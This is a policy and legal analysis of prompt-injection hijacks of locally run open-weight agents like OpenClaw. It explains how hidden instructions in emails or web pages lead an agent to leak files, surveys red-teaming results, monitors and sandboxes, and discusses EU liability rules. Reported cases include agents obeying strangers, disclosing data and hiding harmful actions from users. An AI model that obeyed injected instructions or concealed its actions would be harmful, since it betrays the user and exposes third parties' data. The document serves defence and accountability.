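# Who bears responsibility when locally run open-weight agents are hijacked

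## What happens when a locally run agent is hijacked, and who is involved

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks for someone, such as answering email, booking meetings or sorting files. Some people run agents on their own computers, with models they have downloaded for free, so that their data doesn't have to pass through an AI company's servers. These agents are known to be vulnerable to instructions that an outsider puts into an email or a web page. An agent that reads the instructions may follow them and send out its owner's private data. One party publishes the model, another writes the program around it, someone may package the two together, and someone runs the result. No single legal rule settles which of them must prevent such a leak and which must pay for it.

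### The parts of a locally run agent

A language model is a file of numbers, called weights, which are set during training. A computer uses them to continue a given text. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run, whether or not its maker also publishes the training data and code. Well-known families include Qwen, DeepSeek and Llama. On its own, a model can only produce text, so it cannot open a mailbox, for example.

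The scaffold is the program that assembles the model's input text and gives the model tools for actions such as reading a file, sending an email or running a command. The model chooses an action by writing a tool call, which is text in a set format. The scaffold recognises the format and carries out the action.

OpenClaw is a very popular scaffold of this kind. The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger first published it in November 2025, and it is free to use and change under the MIT licence. The user installs one process on a laptop or server and talks to the assistant through WhatsApp, Telegram or another chat app. OpenClaw's FAQ lists everyday uses such as summarising the inbox and calendar, drafting emails and filling in web forms. A non-profit, the OpenClaw Foundation, looks after the project. It relies on donations and sells no subscription or hosted service.

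An assistant that handles email needs access to the mailbox, but it usually has access to more than that. According to OpenClaw's *The trust boundary*, commands run on the owner's machine without the owner's approval because sandboxing (confining the agent to a sealed-off environment) is off by default. The design assumes one trusted operator. According to OpenClaw's *Security*, an agent with the messaging tool can also send messages across different chat services unless the owner restricts it. Other defaults are stricter. On most chat channels, a stranger who messages the assistant gets a pairing code instead of an answer.

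OpenClaw can use a hosted or a local model. With a hosted model, the text goes to the company that runs it. For a local one, the user installs a program that runs models, such as Ollama, downloads some weights, and picks "Local only" during setup. According to OpenClaw's *Ollama setup*, the setup routine looks for an installed model that can use tools, and if it finds none it can offer to download a recommended one. In the non-interactive version, if the user doesn't name a model, the routine favours smaller qualifying models.

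That preference is hard to reconcile with OpenClaw's *Prompt injection*, where the project tells users not to give smaller models tools or access to untrusted inboxes, because these models are easier to steer. Hardware costs also push people toward smaller models. OpenClaw's *Local models* recommends two top-end Mac Studios or an equivalent machine for comfortable use, at $30,000 or more. Someone with a single ordinary graphics card will run a smaller model.

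### How a hijack works

In a hypothetical case, a self-employed bookkeeper uses an agent that combines A's weights, B's scaffold and an installer from C, a business that packages the two with its own choice of settings. The bookkeeper has connected the agent to a work mailbox and the folder that holds clients' tax files. An email arrives that looks like a routine enquiry but contains hidden text, perhaps white on a white background, with an instruction for any AI assistant to send a certain client's tax file to an outside address.

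The attack has no effect until the bookkeeper gives the agent an ordinary instruction. In *LivePI* (2026), a benchmark that tests agents against such attacks, the instruction is to check the five most recent emails and reply. OpenClaw fetches the messages and passes them to the model as the result of a tool call. The model's input is now one continuous text containing the scaffold's standing instructions, the bookkeeper's request, and the body of a stranger's email.

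An agent can obey a message it reads, whereas an ordinary mail program only displays it. *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (2026) attributes the problem to the architecture, in which data and instructions share the same context window, the text a model works from. *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw* (2026) gives the same cause, since a running model cannot distinguish trusted text from untrusted text in that window.

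Scaffolds include some defences against hijacking. OpenClaw, for example, wraps outside content in markers that label it as untrusted. But the label is more text in the same window, and the model may give it too little weight. The programmer Willison, in *163 posts tagged “prompt-injection”*, summarises research by Charles Ye, Jasmine Cui and Dylan Hadfield-Menell on how models tell apart the tagged sections of their input. The researchers found that a passage's style seems to influence the model more than the tag around it. A model can therefore treat a passage in an email as an authoritative instruction if it is written in the style of one.

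In a prompt injection, an attacker places text in material an agent reads, and the model treats that text as an instruction. If the agent then acts for the attacker, it has been hijacked. The attacker does not have to contact the agent. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (2026) explains that the attacker only needs to plant the text where the agent is likely to fetch it, such as in a web page, a shared document or an attachment. Blocking strangers from the chat is therefore not enough to prevent prompt injection, as OpenClaw warns its users.

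If the hidden passage works, the model writes one tool call to open the tax file and another to attach it to an email, and the scaffold carries out both. The email goes out from the bookkeeper's own account. The attacker didn't have to steal a password or break into anything in the usual sense, because the agent used access that the bookkeeper gave it.

The bookkeeper may not notice either. In one test task from *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens*, hidden text reverses a decision in a document, and the agent reports the reversed decision without mentioning why. In another, a note in a file leads the agent to send an email that the user wanted only as a local draft.

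Such leaks are possible when an agent has private data, is exposed to outside text, and can send things out, a combination Willison calls the "lethal trifecta." The bookkeeper's agent needs all three to do its job. Even then, attacks can fail. Irarrázaval (2026), in *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant*, opened an OpenClaw assistant to the public, and more than 6,000 emails failed to extract a secret from it. But the assistant used a hosted Claude model specifically trained against injection, and Irarrázaval suspects that smaller models would give different results.

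### What local running changes

People choose local models largely for privacy, and local models do improve it. The chipmaker NVIDIA promises in its guide *Run OpenClaw with a Local LLM* that no data leaves the machine unless the user adds cloud or external integrations. But a mailbox is such an integration, and the first use NVIDIA suggests is a "personal secretary" with access to inbox, calendar and files. NVIDIA also strongly advises against running OpenClaw on a main workstation that holds sensitive data. A bookkeeper who wants help with client correspondence will find it hard to follow both recommendations.

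The company that runs a hosted model handles every request, so it can filter what comes in, keep logs, and close accounts. Local models run without such a company and, according to OpenClaw, "skip provider-side filters".

Models use special strings of characters to mark where the user's text ends and the model's own begins. Some local model servers accept those strings even when they appear in the middle of an email, so an attacker could forge the boundary. OpenAI and Anthropic clean up such input on their own servers. For local models, OpenClaw strips out the common strings itself, so a precaution that the hosting company would otherwise take depends on the scaffold's developers and on the user leaving the filter switched on.

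Hosted and locally run models are also repaired differently. In July 2026 Willison described how the researcher Ayush Paul got Claude's chat service to leak a user's name, home city and employer by leading it through a chain of links. Anthropic fixed the flaw for all users by changing how the service's web tool worked. A can publish better weights, but it can't change the copy on the bookkeeper's disk, which stays as it is until the bookkeeper replaces it.

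B can see little more of what goes wrong than A can. Unless the user turns it off, a daily update check sends the Foundation the software version and some details of the machine running OpenClaw. According to OpenClaw, the check never includes prompts, messages or the name of the model. Neither A nor B would learn of the hijack, and neither could switch the agent off. Any record of it would be on the bookkeeper's own computer, so a client who wants to sue the bookkeeper may need evidence that the bookkeeper holds.

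Some outside companies are still involved, such as the provider that handles the email. During Irarrázaval's experiment, Google suspended the assistant's account for three days after thousands of incoming emails and a burst of automated requests triggered its fraud detection. A single email with one attachment would probably not have triggered it.

### The people involved

A is the weight releaser, meaning the company, institute or person that publishes a model's weights. B is the scaffold's author. C is the integrator, who combines model, scaffold and settings into a working agent and supplies it to others. The bookkeeper is the end user, who runs the agent and gives it access to accounts and data. The client is the affected person. A stranger now has the client's tax file, though the client never used the agent and may not have known it existed.

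Legal scholars Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) describe a similar supply chain in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*. It runs from the developer of a model, through one or more deployers who adapt it, to the user and then to a "recipient", who experiences the AI's action but had no part in producing it. Their main point is that developers know how their models tend to fail but not what people will use them for, while users know their own purposes but may not know about the failures. Deployers customise the models in the settings where harm occurs, yet they are often smaller and less technically capable than developers.

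Reed and colleagues conclude from this that holding one party solely responsible would make it answerable for things outside its knowledge and control. They would still hold the regulated user primarily responsible, with developers and deployers sharing responsibility according to what they contributed and could have prevented. They are considering firms such as banks, which typically get their AI through a cloud provider and have their own compliance obligations. A bookkeeper with a downloaded agent is a weaker candidate for primary responsibility. The parties are also less closely connected, since A and B may have no dealings with each other and may never learn that C combined their work.

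One person can hold several of these roles. A bookkeeper who downloads the weights and the scaffold separately and connects them does the integrator's work, though without supplying the result to anyone else. If the bookkeeper's own bank details leak, the bookkeeper is both the end user and the affected person. A scaffold's developer takes on part of the integrator's job when the setup routine recommends and downloads a model, as OpenClaw's can. NVIDIA publishes instructions and sells the hardware, so it doesn't fit neatly into any of the four supply and user roles.

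Some suppliers have said where they think their responsibility stops. OpenClaw's threat model excludes prompt injection that bypasses no security boundary from the scope of its vulnerability reporting. NVIDIA tells readers that they cannot eliminate all risk and should proceed at their own risk. These statements show what responsibility a supplier is willing to take on, but a court or regulator may not accept those limits.

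The attacker is the most culpable person involved, but victims can seldom recover money from them. The client would first have to find out who sent the email, and the only traces may be a throwaway address and a log on the bookkeeper's laptop. The sender may also live in a country where a judgment is hard to enforce, or may have nothing worth seizing. The client's claim will therefore usually be against someone who did not intend the harm.

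### Duty, compensation and fair cost

"Who is responsible?" runs together three questions that can have different answers.

Regulators enforce the duty to secure the agent, and can order a firm to fix insecure software, or fine it, before anyone has lost a file. A victim can sue for compensation, but normally only for a loss that the law recognises. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* also distinguishes regulatory fines from civil damages. Who ought to carry the cost is a separate question of fairness and good policy. C might meet every security rule and still owe the client money. A might owe nothing under any current law, but someone could still argue that A should pay because it trained the model and was best able to make it resistant to hijacking.

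Compensation depends heavily on whether a court applies strict liability or negligence, a choice that Axios reports is a core dispute over AI agents. Strict liability applies whether or not anyone was careless. For a product, the victim has to show that a defect caused the damage, and the maker's best efforts are not a defence in themselves. Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. The victim has to show what a careful person in the same position would have done, and that the failure to do it led to the loss.

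The bookkeeper's client would have to argue different things under strict liability and negligence. Under strict liability, the question is whether an agent that obeys a stranger's email counts as defective. A negligence case would instead examine conduct, either whether C should have shipped the installer with the sandbox off or whether the bookkeeper should have given the agent access to a folder full of tax files.

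## What each party can do to prevent a hijack

It is hard to blame people for something they could not have changed, so what A, B, C and the bookkeeper can each do about a hijack, and how well it works, matters before any legal rule applies. Researchers measured a good deal of this in 2026, mostly in simulated workspaces and often on models far too big for a bookkeeper's computer.

### The weight releaser

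A model's developer can train it to ignore instructions that turn up in emails and web pages, publish test results, and release better versions later. Training helps, and some companies are much better at it than others. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition that the security company Gray Swan ran with several AI companies and the UK and US government AI institutes. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models. In most scenarios, an attempt counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and its reply to the user gave no sign of it. Every model was hijacked at least once, and success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

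A rate of 0.5% understates the risk, because Opus 4.5 failed in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the final results and an attacker who can keep trying needs only one success. But the competitors had an easier job than real attackers, since they could read the conversation beforehand and knew exactly which action they had to trigger.

Open-weight models did worse on the whole than closed models, whose makers keep the weights private. When the researchers replayed 2,679 successful attacks, 53% worked on the open-weight Qwen3 VL 235B and 2.5% on the closed Opus 4.5. But closed models can be weak too, as 45% of the attacks worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro. New versions can fix much of this weakness, and only 16% worked on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro.

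The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) helped analyse the results. Its *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that attacks that beat the robust models tended to work on the weaker ones too, but not the other way round. An attacker who finds a way past a strong hosted model can therefore probably reuse it on a weak local one.

CAISI has also tested open-weight models itself. In 2025 NIST, the standards agency to which CAISI belongs, reported that agents running DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions than agents running US frontier models. A newer Chinese model, GLM-5.2, did much better. For CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), evaluators gave agents a simulated workspace with attacks planted in its emails, calendar entries and documents. They started from 31 publicly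 known attacks and, for each of four malicious tasks, used whichever worked best on each model. None of these attacks hijacked GLM-5.2. Against an automated system that tailors attacks to the model, GLM-5.2 resisted longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the closed US ones.

CAISI ran the closed models with their makers' usual filters and the open ones without any, so part of the remaining gap may come from the filters rather than the weights.

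Z.ai published no hijacking results. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives results for the company's open-weight model, Beam, and ten others. Each test hid a fake user request, such as one to forward a security code to an outside address, in material the agent read. With no defensive instructions in the scaffold, the attack succeeded in 0% to 45% of episodes, depending on the model. Beam's rates were 3.1% and 3.6% on two sets of tasks. The rates for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 were at or near zero.

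Those three models look almost immune until the attacker can adapt. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) had 16 AI agents attack the target model in each of 100 scenarios. The agents wrote injections, saw how the model reacted, shared notes and tried again, up to 320 times in all. After 150 tries, Google's closed Gemini 4 Argon had resisted in 87 scenarios, but the older Gemini 3.6 Flash, also closed, had resisted in only three. Kimi K3 had resisted in five, and GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in one each. After all 320 tries, Argon had resisted in 66 and Kimi K3 in one. The researchers work at Google DeepMind, but they switched off Google's external defences, so the test compares the models alone.

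GLM-5.3 resists nearly every attack in one test and almost none in the other, partly because the attacker in the second test learns. The attackers' goals also differed. Reflection's test used goals that look like theft, while Kurakin and colleagues mostly used harmless ones, such as logging a blood-pressure reading during a tutoring booking, so that a model couldn't pass just by recognising danger. The bookkeeper's case is somewhere in between, because emailing tax files is an ordinary part of the job.

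So when A publishes a rate of 0% against one fixed attack, C and the bookkeeper learn little more than that the model resists that attack. Open weights also let an attacker download the model the bookkeeper uses and try thousands of emails on it in private. Kurakin and colleagues also mention attacks in which the attacker calculates the wording from the weights, which are possible only on open models, though they work less well on large recent ones.

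The models people run at home are probably even more vulnerable than Beam, which has 501 billion parameters, far more than an ordinary graphics card can handle. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) reports attacks on five models that produce compliance documents, three of them small enough for a home computer. The attacks worked 89.7% of the time on Qwen2.5-7B, 85.5% on Llama-3.1-8B and 83.8% on Mistral-7B, against 55.8% on GPT-4o and 10.7% on Claude Sonnet 5. The three small models are fairly old, and newer ones may do better.

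Training a model to resist prompt injection may not prevent a hijack either. Meta's open-weight SecAlign 70B was trained for this purpose, but in a small experiment in *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), attacks on it succeeded 17.5% of the time, the same rate as for an agent with no defence.

A also cannot take a release back. A can delete the download page, but that doesn't reach the copies on people's disks or the ones that others have uploaded elsewhere. (Whether being able to publish a better version counts as control in law is a question for product liability.)

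A also has no control over what others do to the weights. CAISI notes that people who host a model themselves can get around its safeguards, however robust, and that known methods can remove a model's refusals. CAISI is concerned there with misuse by the person running the model. A bookkeeper has no reason to remove a defence against injection, but someone who trains the model further on accounting data could weaken that defence by accident, and A would never find out.

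### The scaffold author

B writes the code that turns a tool call into an action, so B can stop an attack even after it has fooled the model.

The simplest measure is to add a short policy to the scaffold, as Reflection AI does, telling the model that tool outputs are data and that only the user's request counts as an instruction. With the policy on, the success rate of Reflection's fixed attack on GPT-OSS-120B fell from 32.5% to 5.2% on one set of tasks and from 38.6% to 11.6% on the other. No model lost more than about five percentage points on ordinary tasks. That is a very good result for so small a change, and there seems to be little reason to ship a scaffold without it. But the policy, like OpenClaw's warning labels, is only text, and Reflection says the results don't cover attackers who adapt to it.

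A sturdier approach is to assume that the model will sometimes obey the attacker and to check its actions from outside. Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar (2026), in *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, tested several such checks. For the bookkeeper, the strictest would work roughly like this:

1. The bookkeeper asks the agent to check the five latest emails and reply. The scaffold treats this request as the only trusted statement of what the bookkeeper wants, and grants permissions for this task alone, such as reading the inbox and replying to those five senders.
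2. The model reads the emails, including the hidden passage, and proposes to send a client's tax file to an outside address.
3. Before anything happens, a monitor compares the proposed call with the permissions. The monitor is an ordinary program with fixed rules. It checks the details of the call, such as the recipient, as well as the name of the tool.
4. A second rule covers confidential data. Without it, an attacker could ask for the tax file in a reply to the attacker's own email, which the bookkeeper did authorise.
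5. The scaffold carries out the call only if it passes both checks.

The monitor doesn't take instructions from the email, so clever wording can't change its decision. In tests with two small open-weight Qwen models, each run through 156 attack episodes, the models proposed the attacker's action in 64% and 84% of episodes, and the monitor let it through in 1.3% and 7.7%. The larger model proposed the attacker's action more often, so size alone doesn't predict resistance.

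A monitor's quality greatly affects how many attacks it stops. Out of 33 working attack variants, a monitor that checked only which tool the model tried to use would have admitted 27. A monitor that also checked the details would have admitted 18 if its checks were careless and six if they were careful, while the task-specific version would have admitted one. More checking of recipients and file paths won't catch the attacks that remain, because they misuse something the user did permit, for example by putting a phishing link into an authorised email.

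Such defences can also make an agent less useful. In a simulation by Aljumaily and colleagues, an agent with the strictest monitor still completed 98% of its ordinary tasks, but the simulation covered only 13 kinds of task and didn't use a real model. Results for a better-known design, CaMeL, are less encouraging. CaMeL works out the steps of a task from the user's request and then enforces rules on where data may go. Aljumaily and colleagues cite a result of 77% of tasks solved in a standard benchmark, against 84% for an undefended agent. In the experiment in *The Devil is in the Context*, CaMeL cut successful attacks from 17.5% to 2.5%, but the agent scored only 27.5% for usefulness. With a filter called PromptArmor, 7.5% of attacks succeeded, but the agent scored 90% for usefulness.

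A strict design limits some tasks much more than others. If a bookkeeper tells the agent to "do what Anna asks in her email", the email has to supply the instructions, and a strict design will get in the way. Someone who only wants a summary of the inbox loses very little.

Isolation is another of B's tools. Once the user turns on OpenClaw's sandbox, the standard version has no network access and can't write to the system's main files. A command meant for the sandbox fails if there isn't one, instead of running on the computer itself. These restrictions would stop a hijacked agent from running a command to upload a folder. They wouldn't necessarily stop it from misusing an email tool, because OpenClaw keeps its messaging connections and credentials outside the sandbox.

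OpenClaw's *Security trust model* says that authentication controls who can give the assistant commands, and that sandboxing and separate machines provide strong boundaries, while defensive prompts only reduce risk. It describes approval requests as "guardrails for operator intent" and not a barrier between hostile users. Running commands without asking is a deliberate choice. The project tells owners to "assume the model can be manipulated" and to limit the damage a manipulated model can do.

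The project leaves hijacks like the bookkeeper's out of vulnerability reports, which is defensible because B can't fix the model. The exclusion is less convincing as an account of what B could have prevented, since B also decided to leave the strong boundary off.

B does accept responsibility for fixing some flaws. OSV, a public database of software vulnerabilities, lists one under the title *OpenClaw's gateway config mutation guard allowed unsafe model-driven config writes*. OpenClaw's developers kept a list of settings that the model wasn't allowed to change, but they had to update it by hand, and it fell behind as the software gained new settings. A hijacked model with access to the relevant tool could therefore make lasting changes to how the agent ran commands or connected to the network. B can patch that kind of mistake without making the model smarter.

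Memory can also make a hijack last. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler et al., 2026) explains that OpenClaw keeps an agent's notes and operating instructions in files that the agent can edit, and feeds them back to the model. An injected sentence that gets into one of these files could influence the agent long after the bookkeeper has deleted the email. B could make the instructions read-only, or require approval before outside text goes into long-term memory, but the agent would then learn less from its work.

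### The integrator

C chooses the model, the settings and how updates reach customers. The choice of model alone can make a large difference. Reflection AI ran all 11 models in the same scaffold against the same attack, so the range in results, from 0% to 45%, comes from the models. C can choose a model that scored well without training anything. But the strongest models need expensive hardware, and a good score against a fixed attack may not hold up against an attacker who adapts.

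C can also ship stricter defaults than B does. NVIDIA's *Which Open-Source Stack Adds Policy-Based Security Guardrails to an OpenClaw Assistant?* (2026) describes NemoClaw, a package that limits OpenClaw's file access and outgoing traffic. The agent can reach services on an approved list, and the operator has to approve any others. This makes it harder to send a file to an unknown server, but data can still leave through an approved service, and the default list includes GitHub and Telegram. A product for bookkeepers would have to allow email, which is the route the attacker uses in their case.

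C is in the best position to test the whole combination before a customer relies on it. Even established companies get this wrong. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) describes authorised attempts to break into two proprietary agent products in 2025. The developers of one, a programming assistant that ran on self-hosted open models, relied on user approval, a list of permitted commands and the security of their existing cloud systems. The testers got past all three. They hid instructions where a human reviewer couldn't see them, and some of the permitted commands could do much more than the developers had realised. The developers held that a user who invoked the assistant was "consenting to any and all actions performed by the agent."

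The second product let customers build their own agents and did not limit outgoing connections from the environment where the agents' code ran. Two products are a small sample, and both ran on company servers instead of customers' computers. Still, C could make the same mistakes in an installer, and could fix them without changing the weights.

If the installer has an update function, C can also deliver a patched scaffold and a better model together, so the bookkeeper doesn't have to follow two separate projects. This works only while C stays in business and the bookkeeper leaves updates on.

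### The end user

The bookkeeper decides what the agent can reach, and an injection can't make the agent leak a file it can't open. The bookkeeper could give the agent one client's folder at a time, or let it draft emails but not send them. Willison similarly wants to run his own agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm. These limits also make the agent less useful, since it can't answer questions about files it can't open.

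People are bad at checking each of an agent's actions before approving it. Willison describes an Anthropic study of 1,053 paid developers using its programming agent. Partway through each session, the testers replaced one ordinary permission request with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the developers refused it. Anthropic says its automatic checker would have blocked 89% of these commands. The company was defending its decision to make the checker the default, so it had an interest in the comparison. But the figure for humans is hard to explain away, because these were developers looking at a plainly harmful command. A bookkeeper approving dozens of emails a day is unlikely to be more careful.

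Human approval works better when another safeguard has already removed the worst requests. In a simulation by Aljumaily and colleagues, human review without a monitor failed completely against a hijacked model that kept asking, because the reviewer eventually said yes. A fixed limit on the number of requests restored some protection. Behind a monitor, human review reduced the remaining harm by 62%, with roughly one interruption for every two ordinary tasks. These numbers are only indicative because they depend on an assumption about how quickly reviewers tire.

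The bookkeeper also has to install patches. The flaw in OpenClaw's settings guard stays open on any machine that still runs an affected version.

### Attacks on running agents

Irarrázaval's public challenge is still the most reassuring evidence. Over 2,000 people sent the 6,000 or more failed emails, and the assistant's only special protection was a few lines telling it not to reveal credentials or run commands because of an email. The challenge left Irarrázaval less worried about prompt injection.

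That is fair enough for the model he used, Claude Opus 4.6, but the trial is weak evidence about a less capable local model. The trial was also hard for attackers. Irarrázaval had told the assistant not to reply to emails, although it could, so most attackers got no feedback and couldn't build on a conversation. The assistant noted in its memory that the many emails looked like a security exercise. At first it also read emails in batches, so one obvious attack made it more cautious about the rest, until Irarrázaval changed the set-up. A bookkeeper's agent would get one well-made email among ordinary ones, and answering strangers might be part of its job.

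*Agents of Chaos* shows what can happen under looser conditions. Twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to break a group of OpenClaw agents that had email, a chat server and unrestricted command-line access. Four agents ran on the open-weight Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6, the model from Irarrázaval's trial. Shapira and colleagues document eleven cases in which things went wrong, including agents that obeyed people other than their owners and disclosed sensitive information. They also report attacks that failed. Because these are case studies, they don't give a hijack rate or a fair comparison of the two models. The researchers had also removed most of the restrictions that a careful owner would keep.

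The news article *OpenClaw AI agent tricked into phishing attacks, with user data compromised* (Fadilpašić, 2026) also reports a successful attack on OpenClaw, in a June test where an agent was about as easy to trick as a person. One success proves that such an attack can work, but not how often it would.

These results are compatible. A strong model with a narrow job and no conversation can withstand attacks from thousands of amateurs, while agents that have wide permissions and converse with strangers are easier to hijack. The bookkeeper's agent has a weaker model than Irarrázaval's and needs more freedom, so the most important measures are those that still work when the model fails to resist an attack. B and C mainly control these measures, though the bookkeeper also chooses what to connect to the agent.

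| Party | Lever | Measured effect | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight releaser | Train for resistance and publish new versions | Replayed attacks worked 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on Gemini 3 Pro, as Dziemian and colleagues found | Cannot recall old copies or control further training |
| Scaffold author | Add a defensive prompt | One fixed attack on GPT-OSS-120B fell from 32.5% to 5.2% in a test by Reflection AI | Attackers can adapt their wording |
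| Scaffold author | Check actions outside the model | Two models proposed the attack in 64% and 84% of episodes; the monitor of Aljumaily and colleagues admitted 1.3% and 7.7% | Misses misuse of permitted actions; strict designs can make the agent less useful |
| Integrator | Choose a more resistant model | The same attack worked in 0% to 45% of episodes across 11 models tested by Reflection AI | Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 scored well here but resisted in only one of 100 scenarios against the adaptive attacker of Kurakin and colleagues |
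| End user | Approve each action | 13.6% of developers refused a dangerous command in the study Willison describes | People tire, and attackers can hide instructions from them |
| End user | Connect fewer accounts and files | Data the agent cannot reach cannot leak through it | The agent can do less work |

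## When a free release counts as commercial supply

A and B both give their work away, and EU law is lenient towards some free software. The two most relevant laws are the Cyber Resilience Act (CRA), which sets security duties for hardware and software products, and the revised Product Liability Directive (PLD), which lets people claim for damage from defective products without proving carelessness. Both deal mainly with products supplied in the course of a commercial activity. If A's release doesn't count as commercial supply, the PLD doesn't apply to A and the CRA imposes light duties at most, even if A could easily have trained the model to ignore the email that fooled the bookkeeper's agent.

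### The two tests

cyberresilienceact.eu's *The Cyber Resilience Act* reproduces the text of the law, including Article 3(22), which covers any supply "in the course of a commercial activity", paid or free. The PLD uses nearly the same words. A bank's free app is therefore a commercial product, even though nobody pays for it. EU product law calls the first such supply "placing on the market".

Neither law defines commercial activity. A March draft of the European Commission's *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (2026) refers readers to the Commission's general guide to product rules. That guide describes commercial activity as providing goods in a business-related context, which depends on such things as how regularly someone supplies them and with what intention. Recital 15 of the CRA adds examples. (Recitals are the numbered paragraphs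 before a law's articles. Courts use them to interpret the articles, but they create no duties by themselves.)

Article 3(48) of the CRA defines free and open-source software (FOSS) as software "the source code of which is openly shared" under a licence that lets anyone access, use, modify and redistribute it. Under recital 18, supplying FOSS is not a commercial activity if its manufacturer doesn't monetise it, regardless of who paid for the development. A could therefore spend a large amount of investors' money on training and still benefit from that rule. Article 2(2) of the PLD contains a separate exclusion for FOSS.

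| Point | CRA | PLD |
|---|---|---|
| Basic test | Article 3(22): supply in the course of a commercial activity, paid or free | Article 4: nearly the same wording |
| FOSS | Recital 18: supply is not commercial if the manufacturer does not monetise the software | Article 2(2): excludes FOSS "developed or supplied outside the course of a commercial activity" |
| Personal data as a condition of use | Recital 15: commercial, unless the data serve only security, compatibility or interoperability | Recital 14: the same rule |
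| Other signs of commerce | Recital 15: support priced above cost, a platform for selling other services, donations above cost | Recital 14: names only a price and personal data |
| Non-profits | Recital 18: outside the market if all earnings after costs go to non-profit aims | Recital 14: outside "in principle", unless the supply is commercial |
| Free component in a commercial product | The product's manufacturer must check the component | Recital 15: the product's manufacturer can be liable, the component's author is not |
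| Hosted access | Not a product on that basis alone | Recital 13: a product, even if users reach it over a network |

The PLD may cover as many free releases as the CRA, even though it lists fewer signs of commercial activity. Recital 14 keeps a general exception for any supply in the course of a commercial activity, and a court could easily turn to the CRA for further examples. Non-profits may even be worse off under the PLD. In the March draft, the Commission concluded that a non-profit's free browser is not on the market in the CRA's sense, even though it earns money through deals with search engines. Under the PLD, an injured person could argue that those deals make the supply commercial.

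The Commission published its final guidance on the CRA on 27 July 2026 as C(2026) 5252. Thomas Murray's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) says the guidance needs no further approval, but cyberresilienceact.eu's *European Commission guidance on the CRA* says formal adoption must wait for all the language versions. The disagreement matters little in practice because the guidance is not binding either way. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the CRA means, though national authorities will probably follow the Commission's interpretation.

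Release dates can also keep a model outside these laws. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) explains that under the final guidance, a company places a software version on the market when it first supplies that version. Later downloads of the same version don't count as new placements. Most CRA duties start on 11 December 2027, so weights that a company first supplied in 2026 would stay outside most of the CRA even if the bookkeeper downloaded them in 2029, unless someone had substantially modified them. But variants with different components, settings or functions are separate products, so a 2028 version that A retrained for accountants could be covered. The PLD applies only to products that come onto the market after 9 December 2026.

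### What counts as making money

Orrick reports that, under the final guidance, responsibility for FOSS falls on whoever publishes it and has primary control over its development, releases and distribution. People who contribute code without that control are not responsible for the project. Under the March draft, technical permission to change the code does not by itself make someone responsible. A volunteer who fixes a bug in B's scaffold therefore takes on no CRA duties for it.

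Charging for the software itself makes the publisher a manufacturer. When a company sells one version and gives away an almost identical "community version", the draft describes them as different products, so the paid version doesn't make the free one commercial. The final guidance keeps this result. The company is the manufacturer of the paid version and has the lighter duties of an open-source steward for the free one. An individual who offers both has no CRA duties for the free version.

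A publisher can also make money from free software indirectly. In one of the European Commission's draft examples, a free VPN app, which routes a user's internet traffic through other servers, lets users pay for extra servers. The app is a commercial product because the publisher sells a service through it.

Free software also counts as commercial if users must let the publisher process their personal data for any purpose beyond "improving the security, compatibility or interoperability" of the program, according to the final guidance quoted by Lewis Silkin (2026). OpenClaw's daily update check is unlikely to meet that test, since users can turn it off. Model downloads can come closer to meeting it. Meta, for instance, has put Llama weights behind a form that asks for details such as name, date of birth and affiliation. If a releaser used such details for marketing, an otherwise free model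 could become a commercial product under both laws.

Paid support doesn't make free software commercial as long as users can get the software without buying the support. A company may publish a tool for free and separately sell training or consultancy, but an edition sold with technical assistance is a commercial product. Under the March draft, however, individuals may bundle support with their software without making it commercial if the price only covers their costs, including reasonable living expenses.

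Accepting donations usually doesn't make a release commercial either. Orrick notes that a donation link doesn't show an intention to make a profit, even if the donations exceed the product's costs. But the software is commercial if the donation works like a price, as in a draft example where a publisher gives security updates only to donors.

If B is a donation-funded non-profit like the OpenClaw Foundation, it probably doesn't place its scaffold on the market. C is a manufacturer if it sells the installer, and might still be one if it gives the installer away to help sell bookkeeping services. If C keeps its own code private, the installer isn't FOSS and C can't rely on the FOSS rules. The bookkeeper who connects a model and a scaffold for use in the office is not a manufacturer under either law, because the bookkeeper supplies nothing to anyone.

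### Who is a steward

The CRA created the role of open-source steward for organisations that support important free software without selling it. Article 3(14) defines a steward as a legal person, other than a manufacturer, whose purpose is to provide sustained support for developing specific FOSS products "intended for commercial activities" and who ensures those products remain viable. Stewards must have a cybersecurity policy and have some reporting duties, but authorities cannot fine them for breaches, according to the European Commission's page on open source and the CRA.

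Recital 19 lists hosting a project's code, governing the project and steering its development as kinds of sustained support. "Intended for commercial activities" means that businesses are expected to use the software in their own products or services. The steward does not have to earn anything from the software. The OpenClaw Foundation fits this description well because it looks after a project that NVIDIA has built into its own package.

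An individual can never be a steward. According to heise online's *Cyber Resilience Act*, a working group on open-source compliance says most projects have no steward. The Eclipse Foundation's *Update to the Stewards white paper* says an organisation's status must be assessed separately for each project, so one company can be the steward of one program and the manufacturer of another.

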